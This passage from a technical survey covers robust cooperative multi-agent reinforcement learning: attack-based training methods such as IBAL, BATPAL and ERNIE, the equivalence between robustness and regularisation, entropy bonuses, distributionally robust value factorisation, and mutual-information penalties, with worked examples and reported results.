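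Lee and colleagues attack coordination instead of value. Their method, IBAL, divides the team into a smaller group G₁ and a larger group G₂. It then measures how much the actions of G₂ reveal about what G₁ does and what it sees next. Given the history τ, this mutual information has two parts:

I(o′_G₁, a_G₁; a_G₂ | τ) = I(o′_G₁; a_G₂ | a_G₁, τ) + I(a_G₁; a_G₂ | τ),

where o′ is the next observation. IBAL attacks the first part by hiding information and the second by changing actions.

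IBAL chooses what to hide by scoring how strongly each component of an agent's observation depends on each other agent's action. It then sets a fixed number of the highest-scoring components to zero. In a StarCraft example with one unit in G₁ and seven in G₂, IBAL hid 35 components, and the highest-scoring ones were those that show the other group. IBAL can reuse the scores for each new division of the team. During training, it hides each group from the other.

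The action attack replaces G₁'s joint action with the one estimated to have the least mutual information with G₂'s actions. This usually makes the units retreat, and it drives away the unit that heals the others. The theory behind this attack is less clear. If τ contains every agent's history, the two groups' actions have no mutual information in an unattacked decentralised team, because the agents choose independently given their histories. The attack's effect therefore depends on what the estimating model leaves out and on the attacked data it learns from.

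At the start of each episode, IBAL draws the size of G₁ from zero up to a limit of at most half the team. With a limit of four, a fifth of the episodes contain no attack. IBAL also draws a probability for the action attack at each step and raises the upper limit of that probability once the team succeeds often enough. The team learns from these episodes with ordinary QMIX. Lee and colleagues justify this by proving that one can treat the attack as part of an altered environment in which the same policy has the same value. IBAL has no attacker that learns to minimise reward, but it deliberately perturbs both observations and actions.

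Lee and colleagues tested teams with one unit disabled and found that hiding information during training prepared them better than falsifying it. On a map with eight identical units, the team trained with hidden observation components won 88.4% of games, compared with 78.1% for the team trained with random noise in the same components and 38.5% for the team trained with gradient-based perturbations. On a second map, the win rates were 88.7%, 71.9% and 77.6%, respectively. Lee and colleagues suggest that altered observations still contain some information about teammates, so the units continue to rely on them.

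The gradient-based perturbation in this test is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a common attack that shifts each component of the observation by a small fixed amount in the direction that does the most harm according to the network's gradient. ATLA trains a separate attacker by reinforcement learning to choose the false observations. ATSA, another ICML 2025 method, also trains teams against attacks on observations. In all these cases, the agent's policy still chooses the action.

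Li, Guo and colleagues argue that observation attacks matter only through the actions they cause, so training against harmful actions should help against both observation and action attacks. EIR-MAPPO withstood noisy observations that were absent from its training. However, false observations also distort what a properly working agent believes about its teammates, and in experiments by Li, Mao and colleagues, robustness to noisy actions did not always carry over.

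### Attackers graded by severity

BATPAL, by Kazari and Dán, trains one team against attackers from several ranges of severity. Severity is measured by how far an attacker lowers the value of a reference team trained with MAPPO and without attacks. On the five-agent StarCraft map 2s3z, they set this value at 15.3 without an attack and 4 under the worst one. With four equal ranges between these values, a level 1 attacker leaves the value above about 12.5, and a level 4 attacker brings it below about 6.8.

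Each attacker must harm the current team as much as it can while staying in its range. If ρ is the attacker's policy, π the current team and π₀ the reference team, the problem is

min over ρ of V^{π,ρ}, subject to l ≤ V^{π₀,ρ} ≤ h,

where l and h are the limits of the range. The constraint is "external" because it concerns a different team from the objective. The attacker therefore needs two sets of episodes, one with the current team and one with the reference team.

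BATPAL turns the constraint into a penalty and minimises

V^{π,ρ} − λ log(V^{π₀,ρ} − l) − λ log(h − V^{π₀,ρ}).

Each logarithmic term adds a very large penalty near one of the limits. If the attacker still comes too close to a limit or crosses it, the next update does not depend on the current team and moves the attacker back towards the middle of its range. Clipped updates, as in MAPPO, make large jumps less likely.

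Without the constraint, every attacker could learn the same worst-case behaviour. Kazari and Dán prove that two attackers with different effects on the reference team must have different policies if the state is fully observable. However, the guaranteed difference is small, so the attackers may not behave in visibly different ways. With γ = 0.99 and a gap of 10 in value, the KL divergence between their policies is only guaranteed to be at least 0.005.

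In each round of training, BATPAL draws either no attack or a combination of victim and severity level. It runs the two sets of episodes and updates the team and the attacker for that level. A belief network learns to recognise the combination from an agent's history, with the simulator again supplying the correct answer. Five agents and four levels give 21 possibilities, including no attack. The policy receives the network's probabilities as an input.

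Kazari and Dán tested which parts of BATPAL matter by changing one at a time. They used 2s3z and Spread, a navigation task with three agents, and tested against three attacks that were not used in BATPAL's training. One minimises the team's reward, a stealthy one is also meant to look normal, and they trained the third against a different method, Gen-Maxmin. The figures are win rates for 2s3z and normalised rewards for Spread.

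| Version | Spread: no attack | Spread: reward-minimising | Spread: stealthy | Spread: transferred | 2s3z: no attack | 2s3z: reward-minimising | 2s3z: stealthy | 2s3z: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATPAL | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 98% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| No beliefs | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 96% | 33% | 30% | 36% |
| True type given | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 100% | 34% | 42% | 39% |
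| No clipping for attackers | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 96% | 41% | 38% | 41% |
| Fixed attacker types | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 94% | 42% | 14% | 19% |

On 2s3z, removing beliefs cut the win rate against the reward-minimising attack by more than half. In Spread, removing them did less harm and did not change the result against the stealthy attack. Beliefs also helped the Spread team when nobody attacked, perhaps because the agents could tell that it was safe to cooperate.

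Giving the policy the true type instead of an estimate did not restore performance on 2s3z. Kazari and Dán explain that the type indicates an attack's severity but not its behaviour, and two equally severe attacks can require different responses. A learned belief may be more useful against an unfamiliar attack because it depends on what the agent has observed, so the agent can respond as it would to the most similar attack from training. In Spread, however, the true type worked better against the stealthy attack, with a result of 0.78 instead of 0.67.

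In the version with fixed types, the researchers trained the team against four ready-made attackers, each with a different balance between doing harm and avoiding detection. On 2s3z this team won only 14% of games against the stealthy attack, even though the same technique had produced both that attack and the four training attackers, so variety among attackers was not enough. BATPAL's attackers also keep adapting to the team, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this adaptation from the effect of grading by severity.

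The results on 2s3z are sensitive to the settings. Increasing the number of severity levels from three to four raised the win rate against the reward-minimising attack from 16% to 72%, while the corresponding reward in Spread rose only from 0.79 to 0.81. Kazari and Dán give no error bars for these tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### ERNIE: a penalty that requires a search

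Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, justify ERNIE's penalty on sensitive policies with an argument from Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. A policy has Lipschitz constant L_π if, for any two states s and s′,

‖π(·|s) − π(·|s′)‖₁ ≤ L_π ‖s − s′‖.

The left side adds up the sizes of the changes in all action probabilities. For example, if the probability of advancing falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the probability of waiting rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the total change is 0.2. A smaller L_π means a smoother policy.

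Bukharin and colleagues prove that if every observation is wrong by at most ε and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the policy's value changes by at most 2L_πε/(1 − γ)², even if the environment is not smooth. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000L_πε. Two values can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if L_πε is below 0.01, which means the noise must change the action probabilities by less than 0.01 in total at each step.

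Requiring smoothness could also exclude good policies. Bukharin and colleagues address this for environments where rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state, with Lipschitz constants L_r and L_P. The action values then have Lipschitz constant L_Q = L_r + γL_P/(1 − γ). For any positive c, there is a policy whose value is within 2c/(1 − γ) of the best possible and whose Lipschitz constant is at most |A| log|A| L_Q/c, where |A| is the number of actions. Their proof constructs this policy by making the probability of each action increase smoothly with its value.

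The result extends to teams if all agents are treated as one agent with joint actions, but it becomes much weaker. With γ = 0.99 and five actions, a single agent can be within 1 of the best value with a Lipschitz constant of about 1,600L_Q. Three agents with five actions each have 125 joint actions, which raises the constant to about 121,000L_Q. The extension also assumes a policy that sees the joint state, but decentralised agents do not see it. The theorem therefore offers little assurance that a larger team can be both smooth and close to optimal.

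For an agent's observation o_i, ERNIE's penalty is

R(o_i) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(π_i(o_i + δ), π_i(o_i)),

where D measures the difference between the two outputs, for instance by KL divergence. ERNIE finds δ by taking several gradient steps that increase D, then updates the policy to earn reward while reducing the penalty. The search looks for the largest change in the policy's output, whether or not that change would lower the reward.

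The policy and the perturbation can keep reacting to each other, which makes learning unstable. ERNIE therefore treats the perturbation as a function of the policy's parameters and accounts for how the perturbation will respond to the policy's next update. This makes training a Stackelberg game, in which the leader (the policy) anticipates the response of the follower (the perturbation).

A second version, ERNIE-A, addresses teammates that act unexpectedly. Its penalty is the largest squared change in the team's action value that a few agents can cause by changing their actions. The algorithm searches through the agents one at a time, and in the experiments changing a single agent's action was enough.

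This penalty conflicts with tasks that depend on cooperation. In the crate game, cooperation is worth 10, but the value falls to 0 if one robot idles, so the penalty is 100 even though both values are correct. Joint Solo has no penalty because the value stays the same when one robot changes its action. A strong penalty would therefore push the critic to underestimate how much teammates' actions matter.

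Bukharin and colleagues also replaced the searched perturbation with random noise in a traffic-light task. The resulting policies did well with similar noise in their observations but poorly when the cars' speeds changed. At least in that task, searching for the perturbation had a benefit that random noise did not.

### Why adversarial training can fail

Training against a constant threat can remove an agent's reason to cooperate, as an idling teammate does in the crate game. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) reports that M3DDPG can be too pessimistic in tasks that are wholly or partly cooperative. Li, Guo and colleagues criticize M3DDPG and ROMAX on similar grounds, arguing that an attacker is unlikely to control every other agent.

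Beliefs reduce this pessimism but may not remove it. In Kazari and Dán's test of a foraging task without attacks, EIR-MAPPO earned a normalised reward of 0.59, compared with 0.97 for MAPPO. Li, Guo and colleagues had found no such loss in their own experiments. BATPAL earned 1.00 in the foraging task, so adversarial training does not have to reduce performance when there is no attack.

The number of threat scenarios is a separate difficulty. If an algorithm sampled evenly from the 1,023 scenarios for ten agents, each would appear in about 0.1% of episodes, and both the attacker and the team would get little practice in it. Many methods avoid this by assuming a single compromised agent. With three compromised agents out of ten, there are 120 possible groups, and four severity levels bring the total to 480 kinds of attack. Some of these may also be impossible to withstand, and training on those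 teaches a team very little. When a reward-minimising attacker controlled three of ten StarCraft units, BATPAL and the two methods that Kazari and Dán compared with it all had a win rate of 0%.

Attackers can also be weaker than they appear. They learn by gradient descent on a problem with many local optima, so an attacker may settle on one harmful behavior and miss a worse one. The team then learns to handle that behavior and looks robust in training. On 2s3z, for example, EIR-MAPPO won 20% of games against its own attacker but 7% against BATPAL's most severe one. BATPAL reduces this problem by making each attacker search a narrower range, but an attacker can still get stuck within that range. Lee and colleagues identify another cause of weak attackers, which is that QMIX's estimates can be unreliable for actions other than the best. Attackers that rely on those estimates often just move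 back and forth.

A team can overfit to the attacks it has seen, much as nominal training overfits to reliable teammates. Gen-Maxmin trains a team against an attacker that controls an agent half the time. On 2s3z, the team won 64% of games against that attacker but 1% against one trained to defeat RAP. Lee and colleagues likewise found that teams trained on FGSM or Wolfpack often did well against those attacks and much worse against interaction breaking. That comparison favours IBAL, which trains on that kind of attack, but Kazari and Dán saw the same pattern with other attackers.

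A defense such as ROMANCE can fail when an attack differs from the form it assumes. ROMANCE prepares a team for a limited number of attacks. Its win rate on 2s3z was 97% without an attack, but fell to 5% when a severe attacker controlled one agent for the whole game. Kazari and Dán acknowledge that this test is unfair to ROMANCE, since its developers did not design it for a permanently compromised agent.

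## Why a penalty or a pessimistic value can replace an attacker

When the possible disturbances form a simple set, a formula can replace the attacker's search for the worst case. The formula gives a penalty on the policy or a lower estimate of future value, and a team can train with either in an undisturbed simulator.

### The worst reward in a ball

Take a single decision in which action a has nominal reward r₀(a) and the policy chooses it with probability π(a). The true rewards may differ from the nominal ones by any list of changes δ whose Euclidean length, ‖δ‖ = √(Σ δ(a)²), is at most α. These changes alter the average reward by Σ π(a)δ(a). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum cannot fall below −α‖π‖, and it equals −α‖π‖ when δ = −απ/‖π‖. Therefore

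min over ‖δ‖ ≤ α of Σ π(a)[r₀(a) + δ(a)] = Σ π(a)r₀(a) − α‖π‖.

The left side describes an attacker who knows the policy and chooses the rewards. The right side is the nominal reward minus a penalty, which is largest for a policy that always chooses the same action.

If two actions have nominal rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and α = 0.5, always choosing the first scores 1.0 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, because the attacker can put the whole reduction on that action. Choosing each action half the time scores 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.707 ≈ 0.596, because the attacker has to spread the reduction over both. The best policy chooses the first action 4/7 of the time and scores 0.600. If α is 0.1 or less, always choosing the first action is best.

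The shape of the set matters as well as its size. If the attacker could lower each reward by up to 0.5 independently of the other, every policy would lose exactly 0.5 and the nominal policy would still be best. Mixing helps only when the total reduction across both rewards is limited.

### Many steps and uncertain transitions

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) extends this result to a single agent that sees the state and acts over many steps. If only the rewards are uncertain, the robust value of a policy equals its ordinary value with α‖π_s‖ subtracted in every state s, where π_s is the list of action probabilities there. The paper also derives a policy gradient for this case that uses only experience from the nominal environment, whereas earlier robust methods sampled from many possible environments and updated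 the policy on the worst outcome.

Uncertain transitions add a second term. With radius α_r for rewards and α_P for transition probabilities, the penalty in state s becomes

(α_r + γα_P‖v‖)‖π_s‖,

where v lists the values of all states. Transition errors cost more when future values are large, so the penalty now depends on the values that the agent is trying to learn. The formula is also cautious, since the ball contains changes after which the probabilities no longer add up to 1. If every state had the same value, no real change in the transitions could matter, yet the penalty would still be positive.

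Derman and colleagues' guarantee that their value updates converge requires α_P to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√|S|), where |S| is the number of states, and to satisfy a second limit that depends on the nominal transitions. With γ = 0.99 and 25 states, the first limit is about 0.002, which allows less than 0.15 percentage points of probability to shift from one next state to another after an action. With 10,000 states, the first limit is about 0.0001.

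Using the penalty takes far less computation than robust optimisation. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating a fixed policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with robust optimisation, and both methods found the same values. An ordinary, non-robust evaluation took 0.008 seconds. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and roughly 100 seconds with robust optimisation. The experiment compared computing times, so it confirms the formula but does not measure how well the policies perform in a changed environment.

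### Maximum-entropy learning

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already reward an agent for being unpredictable. Maximum-entropy learning maximises the return plus a bonus at each step, equal to the policy's entropy times a coefficient. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) identifies disturbances that this bonus protects against.

For one decision and a coefficient of 1, the attacker may replace the rewards r with any rewards r̃ that satisfy

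log Σ exp[r(a) − r̃(a)] ≤ ε.

Here ε is the attacker's budget and H(π) is the policy's entropy in nats. The worst-case average reward is then the nominal average plus H(π) − ε. Since ε is the same for every policy, maximising the worst case means maximising the nominal average reward plus entropy.

In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, an attacker with a budget of ln 2 can reduce the score of always choosing the first action to 0.31, while the even mixture still scores 0.95. With that budget, one reward can fall only if the other rises by at least as much, so the attacker cannot hurt an agent that chooses both actions equally often. Entropy therefore protects against errors about which action is better, but much less against all rewards falling together.

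Transitions are harder. Eysenbach and Levine derive a lower bound on the worst-case return, not an equality, and it requires training on a different reward. With T steps and positive rewards, the agent must maximise

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′ | s, a)

plus its own entropy. The last term of r̄ favours actions with unpredictable outcomes, and computing it generally requires a model of the environment. The set of transitions covered grows with the policy's entropy, so a larger entropy coefficient should provide more protection.

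However, the printed inequality cannot hold in general. In a one-step task with one state, a reward of 1 and two equally likely actions, the bound is 2, but the return plus entropy is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, whatever the transitions. The formula probably omits the attacker's budget, which lowers the worst case in the one-step formula. The theorem is therefore better evidence that entropy helps than of how much it helps. Derman and colleagues separately criticize the analysis for treating uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions one at a time, and say the link to transitions is weak.

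The experiments support the general claim for single agents. In a peg-insertion task, a search algorithm moved the hole to wherever each trained policy did worst. Both standard and maximum-entropy learning succeeded after small moves, but only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard policy always took the same one. In tests with changed masses, maximum-entropy learning with a large entropy coefficient did about as well as two methods trained against adversaries, or better. When a disturbance displaced a puck mid-episode, only the policy with the largest coefficient withstood the bigger displacements.

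Random noise was not an adequate substitute for maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, adding noise to a standard policy helped the agent get around a new obstacle but also drove it into penalized areas. The maximum-entropy policy behaved predictably near those areas and varied its route elsewhere.

An equivalence can also leave the hard part of a robust problem unsolved. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any set of possible rewards, some reward function makes maximum-entropy learning produce the robust policy. But the proof sets that function to log π*(a | s), where π* is the robust policy itself, so constructing the function requires solving the robust problem first.

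### Several players with uncertain rewards

*Roping in Uncertainty* extends the equivalence to Markov games. When rewards are uncertain and the worst case can differ from state to state, the robust Nash equilibria are exactly the ordinary Nash equilibria of a game with penalties. For one common kind of ball, the penalty for player i is α_i‖π_i‖‖π_−i‖, where π_−i is the joint policy of the other players. The other players' randomness also affects the penalty, because an attacker gains less by ruining a rare outcome.

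Entropy also fits this framework, although the matching set of rewards changes with the policy. (The lower limit that *Roping in Uncertainty* prints for this set is τ log π, where τ is the entropy coefficient. With that sign, the worst case would penalise entropy instead of rewarding it. Derman and colleagues have log(1/π), which gives the right result.)

Removing the attacker does not always make the game easy to solve. Finding a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a one-step, two-player zero-sum game. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, which has no known fast algorithm. The problem is hard because each player prepares for a different worst case. For any two-player game with payoffs A and B, one can choose a zero-sum game and reward errors so that the first player's worst case is A and the second player's is B. The robust game then has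 the same equilibria as the game with payoffs A and B, which need not be zero-sum.

Fast algorithms exist for two-player zero-sum games in which the penalty splits into one strongly convex part for each player. Each player can treat the other's part as a constant, so the penalised game remains zero-sum. Penalising only the norm of a player's own policy has this effect.

An equilibrium may still be a poor outcome for a team with a shared reward, as when every agent chooses Solo in the crate game. Robustness to uncertain rewards also does not make the team robust to a teammate that idles.

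### Pessimistic values from ordinary experience

A second approach lowers the value estimates and leaves the policy unconstrained. In ordinary value learning, the Bellman update sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. A distributionally robust update replaces that average with the lowest average that any transition probabilities in a set around the nominal ones would produce.

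Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, use two such sets. In ρ-contamination, nature follows the nominal transitions with probability 1 − ρ and does anything it likes with probability ρ. If the worst outcome is a failed state worth nothing, the update becomes

Q(**h**, **a**) = r + γ(1 − ρ) E[max over **a**′ of Q(**h**′, **a**′)],

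where **h** is the joint history. This is the ordinary update with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the discount falls to 0.891 and the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), from 100 steps to about 9.

The other set contains all transitions within total variation distance ρ. The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, and a failed state is worth 0. With ρ = 0.1, nature moves a tenth of the probability from the best outcome to the failed state, which reduces the average from 9.2 to 8.2. Contamination reduces it to 0.9 × 9.2 = 8.28. For values V of the next state, the formula is

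max over η of {(1 − ρ)η − E[(η − V)₊]},

where (x)₊ is x if positive and 0 otherwise. The expectation uses nominal transitions, so a network can learn the threshold η from ordinary experience. In the example, η = 10 gives 9 − 0.2 × 4 = 8.2.

In a team, each agent must also be able to choose its action alone. QMIX allows this by ensuring that the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action. This property can fail if each agent maximizes its own worst-case value. Suppose agent 1 chooses between X and Y, agent 2 has nothing to decide, and the team's value is the sum of the two agents' values. In environment A, agent 1's value is 10 for X and 6 for Y, and agent 2's value is 0. In environment B, agent 1's value is 2 for X and 6 for Y, and agent 2's value is 10. The team's worst case is 10 with X and 6 with Y, so X is the better choice. But agent 1's own worst case is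 2 with X and 6 with Y, so it chooses Y.

Qu and colleagues therefore base all individual values on the same environment, the one that is worst for the team when it takes its robust joint action. In the example, this environment is A, so agent 1 chooses X. Qu and colleagues prove that the individual choices then match the robust joint action for QMIX and for two related methods, VDN, which adds up the agents' values, and QTRAN, which learns a separate joint value and ties the individual values to it. The proof requires that the chosen method can represent the values in every environment in the set. They also assume that the agents' observations together reveal the full state. If the real environment is in the set, the exact robust value is never higher than the true value. A trained network only approximates the robust value, so this guarantee does not apply to its estimates.

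They tested the methods on simulated heating and cooling of buildings. The agents trained in one environment and then worked in others with a different climate, season or both. GroupDR, an earlier robust method, trained on several environments. These are the normalised rewards when both climate and season changed, with standard errors over five training runs:

| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
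| Ordinary | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
| Total variation | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| ρ-contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |

Some results fall outside the 10–40% improvement over ordinary training that Qu and colleagues describe. Total variation raised VDN's reward by 43% and QMIX's by 9%, while contamination raised QMIX's and QTRAN's by less than 5%. The smaller gains are within the statistical uncertainty. When only the season changed, total variation improved all three methods by 2% to 6%, while contamination slightly reduced VDN's reward. Robust training did not always reduce performance in the original environment, and in several cases it improved performance there too.

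The researchers chose ρ by testing candidate policies in two of the altered climates. The training data contained no disturbances, but knowing what a realistic disturbance looked like helped them choose ρ.

They also trained VDN and QMIX with contamination on a StarCraft map where three units face five, then added noise to the enemy positions each unit observed. Win rates rose for small values of ρ and fell for larger ones. Contamination only shortens the planning horizon, so tuning the discount factor of ordinary QMIX could have produced the same policies. None of these tests included a teammate that departed from its policy.

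### How much experience the guarantees require

Even an exact robust update can need too much data. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, and estimating the outcome of each one in every state is impractical. This exponential growth in joint actions with the number of agents is called the curse of multiagency.

Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removes it for total variation sets around the transitions of every joint action. The result concerns robust coarse correlated equilibria in games with known rewards and a simulator that returns a next state for any chosen state and joint action. If S is the number of states, A the largest number of actions of any one agent, H the number of steps, ε the accuracy and D the smaller of H and 1/ρ, about

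S A H⁵D⁴/ε⁴

samples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound for the same sets was S H³D/ε² times the number of joint actions.

The obstacle was that the average of worst-case values can differ from the worst-case value of the averaged transitions. In Wang's example, two possible next states have values of 0 and 1, ρ is 1/2, and the other players are equally likely to cause either state. If nature acts after seeing what they did, the worst-case value is 0 in one case and 1/2 in the other, an average of 1/4. If the transitions are averaged first, nature can move all the remaining probability to the state worth 0, so the worst-case value is 0. One simulated transition therefore cannot provide an unbiased estimate. Wang draws a batch of n transitions for the joint action the players choose each round, which limits the average error to the range of future values divided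 by 2√n, regardless of the number of states.

The new bound is lower than the earlier one only for large teams. With 100 steps, ρ = 0.1, five actions per agent and an accuracy of 1, it drops below the earlier bound at twelve agents, where it is still about 5 × 10¹⁴ samples per state.

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* covers very large or infinite state spaces by assuming that each agent's average transitions and rewards are linear in d known features. Its bound on the number of samples is H⁹d³/ε⁴, where H⁹ alone is 10¹⁸ if H is 100 steps. Its fictitious uncertainty sets average the nominal transitions over the other agents' actions before taking the worst case, which is the more pessimistic calculation in Wang's example. These results show that the number of samples need not grow exponentially with the size of the team, but it is still far more than anyone could collect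 for a real task.

### Risk aversion towards other players

The methods so far make an agent cautious about rewards or transitions. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, make it cautious about the other players. Each player imagines an adversary who can replace the others' strategies π_−i with different strategies p, but pays a cost D(p, π_−i) for doing so. Written as a reward, the player's objective is

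min over p of {E[R_i(π_i, p)] + D(p, π_−i)}.

If D is the KL divergence from p to π_−i divided by a risk-aversion parameter τ, the minimum is −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τR)], where R is the player's average reward for each action of the others. This formula gives the minimum directly, so again no one has to train the adversary.

Suppose the teammate in the crate game cooperates 90% of the time and idles otherwise. Cooperating with it earns 9 on average. The risk-adjusted value of cooperating is 8.4 for τ = 0.1 and 4.5 for τ = 0.5, while Solo is worth 6 in either case. The agent switches to Solo when τ exceeds about 0.34.

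If the teammate never idles in training, however, this version offers no protection. The KL divergence is infinite if p gives any probability to an action that π_−i never uses, so the imagined adversary can only change how often familiar behaviour occurs. The value of Cooperate therefore stays at 10 for every τ. Mazumdar and colleagues also allow the order of the two strategies in the KL divergence to be reversed, which lets the adversary introduce new behaviour at a finite penalty. Cooperating with a teammate that always cooperated in training is then worth 5.2 for τ = 0.5, so the agent prefers Solo.

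The proposed equilibrium combines risk aversion with bounded rationality, a bonus that keeps each player's choices somewhat random. The bonus gives every action some probability, so even the ordinary KL version covers idling. The combination also makes equilibria easier to compute. For two players with the KL penalty and a logarithmic bonus weighted by β₁ and β₂, the condition for this reduces to β₁β₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1. If it holds, simple learning rules find an equilibrium in a matrix game with any payoffs. A similar approach works for Markov games with finitely many steps.

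The randomness is a drawback for a team because an agent that occasionally idles to satisfy the condition is itself an unreliable teammate. The experiments fit the model to people's choices in 13 laboratory games and illustrate it in grid worlds, but they do not test a trained team with a faulty member.

### How far this protection reaches teammates

To one agent, teammates are part of the environment. If a teammate follows its policy with probability 1 − ε at each step and does something else with probability ε, the next-state distribution is (1 − ε)P + εP′, where P is the nominal distribution and P′ results from the deviation. This distribution is within total variation distance ε of P, so a set of radius ε around P contains it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward at each step also changes by at most ε.

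Such a small change can add up over a long task. At each step, the team loses at most ε in immediate reward and γε/(1 − γ) in future value, since no future value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). The discounted sum of these losses is at most ε/(1 − γ)², half the bound Liu and colleagues proved for partial control. With γ = 0.99, this smaller bound reaches the team's maximum return of 100 at ε = 0.01 instead of 0.005.

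A more careful argument gives a tighter bound if deviations occur independently at each step. The team behaves exactly as in training until the first deviation. At worst, that deviation ends all reward, and the expected loss for a team that would otherwise earn 1 per step is the sum of γᵗ[1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ⁺¹] over all steps t.

| Chance of deviation per step | Simple bound on the loss | Loss if the first deviation ends all reward |
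|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 33.4 |
| 1% | 100 | 50.3 |
| 5% | 500 | 84.0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 91.7 |

No better general guarantee is possible, because some tasks end with the first mistake. Larger teams also use up the allowance quickly. If each of nine teammates deviates independently in 1% of steps, at least one deviates in 8.6% of steps, and the loss in the last column would be about 90.

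A compromised agent is a much larger change. If a teammate that always cooperated now always idles, no crates are lifted instead of the nominal game's two, and the total variation distance is 1. A set with that radius contains every possible transition, including ones where Solo fails, which no teammate can cause. With ρ = 1 in the contamination update, the discount factor is zero and the agent ignores the future.

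These sets also allow a new disturbance at every step, regardless of what happened before. An agent therefore gains nothing from working out which teammate is broken, whereas the ex interim policies of Li, Guo and colleagues depend on doing so.

A more suitable set would contain only the transitions that a teammate can cause. In the one-step crate game, this set gives the same 40% threshold as exploitability, and checking three numbers is enough to find the worst action. In a game with many steps, finding a compromised teammate's most harmful behaviour is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and the penalty was supposed to avoid that search.

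## Penalising the mutual information between histories and actions

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, Li and colleagues train agents without searching for a teammate's most harmful behaviour. Their method, MIR3, adds a penalty on the mutual information between histories and actions, I(h;a), to otherwise ordinary training. The less an agent's actions depend on its history, the less a faulty teammate should be able to mislead it. An earlier version of the work, *MIR2* (2023), presents the same idea under that name.

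Cooperative learning methods more often reward mutual information than penalise it. Two earlier methods, social influence and EITI, increase it between pairs of agents, and PMIC increases it between states and joint actions. Li and colleagues argue that coordination of this kind can amplify a single agent's failure. *Mutual-Information Regularized Multi-Agent Policy Iteration* (Wang, Ye and Lu, 2023) proposes a method closer to theirs, for teams whose composition changes. It also puts mutual information into the reward, but only to discourage each policy from relying too much on information about the team.

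### How the algorithm works

Each training episode of MIR3 has four steps:

1. The agents act in the undisturbed environment with their current policies, and the algorithm stores the episode in a buffer.
2. An estimator network learns from the buffer how each agent's actions depend on its history.
3. The algorithm uses this network to compute a penalty for each time step and subtracts it from the reward: r_MI = r − λ Σ_i Î(h_i; a_i), where Î is the estimate for one agent.
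4. The backbone updates its critics and policies as usual, with r_MI in place of r.

Only the fourth step differs between MADDPG, QMIX and MAPPO. The estimator is used only during training, so the trained agents act as quickly as an ordinary team. The *MIR2* preprint reports a weight λ of 0.0005 for MADDPG in StarCraft, 0.0001 for QMIX and 0.00005 for the rendezvous task.

Adding up the agents' separate estimates is a cautious choice. Agents choose actions independently given their histories, so the sum of their mutual informations is never smaller than the mutual information between the joint history and the joint action. The sum is larger when, for example, two agents follow the same random signal, because it counts the signal twice.

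Suppose a teammate moves left or right with equal probability, and a second agent sees the move before choosing its own. Copying the move earns 10, going the other way earns 0, and staying put earns 8 whatever the teammate did. Always copying has a mutual information of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, and always staying has none. The penalised scores are 10 − 0.693λ and 8, so staying becomes the better choice when λ exceeds about 2.9. If the agent can also go the wrong way occasionally, which lowers the mutual information, copying remains better until λ reaches about 3.05. At that point, the best copying policy makes a mistake about 4% of the time.

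Whether the reversal makes the team more robust depends on why copying earns more. Suppose the two agents only have to be on the same side. A compromised teammate then can't do harm through its choice of side, because an agent that copies it still earns 10. Staying put earns 2 less, with or without an attack. Suppose instead that the agent has to reach a hidden target, which an uncompromised teammate always moves towards. A compromised teammate can go the other way, so copying earns 0 while staying put still earns 8.

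In nominal training without exploration noise, the two versions produce the same histories, actions and rewards. MIR3 therefore learns the same policy in both, although the penalty helps in one and hurts in the other. Noise in the teammate's moves would make the rewards differ, since copying a mistaken move would lower the reward only in the second version, but the penalty would still not distinguish between the two kinds of dependence.

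### Estimating the penalty

To compute mutual information exactly, one needs the probability of each action given each history and the overall probability of each action. Most estimators that work from samples give a lower bound, which is a poor target for minimisation because the bound can fall while the true value stays high. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed an upper bound for this purpose. For histories and actions it is

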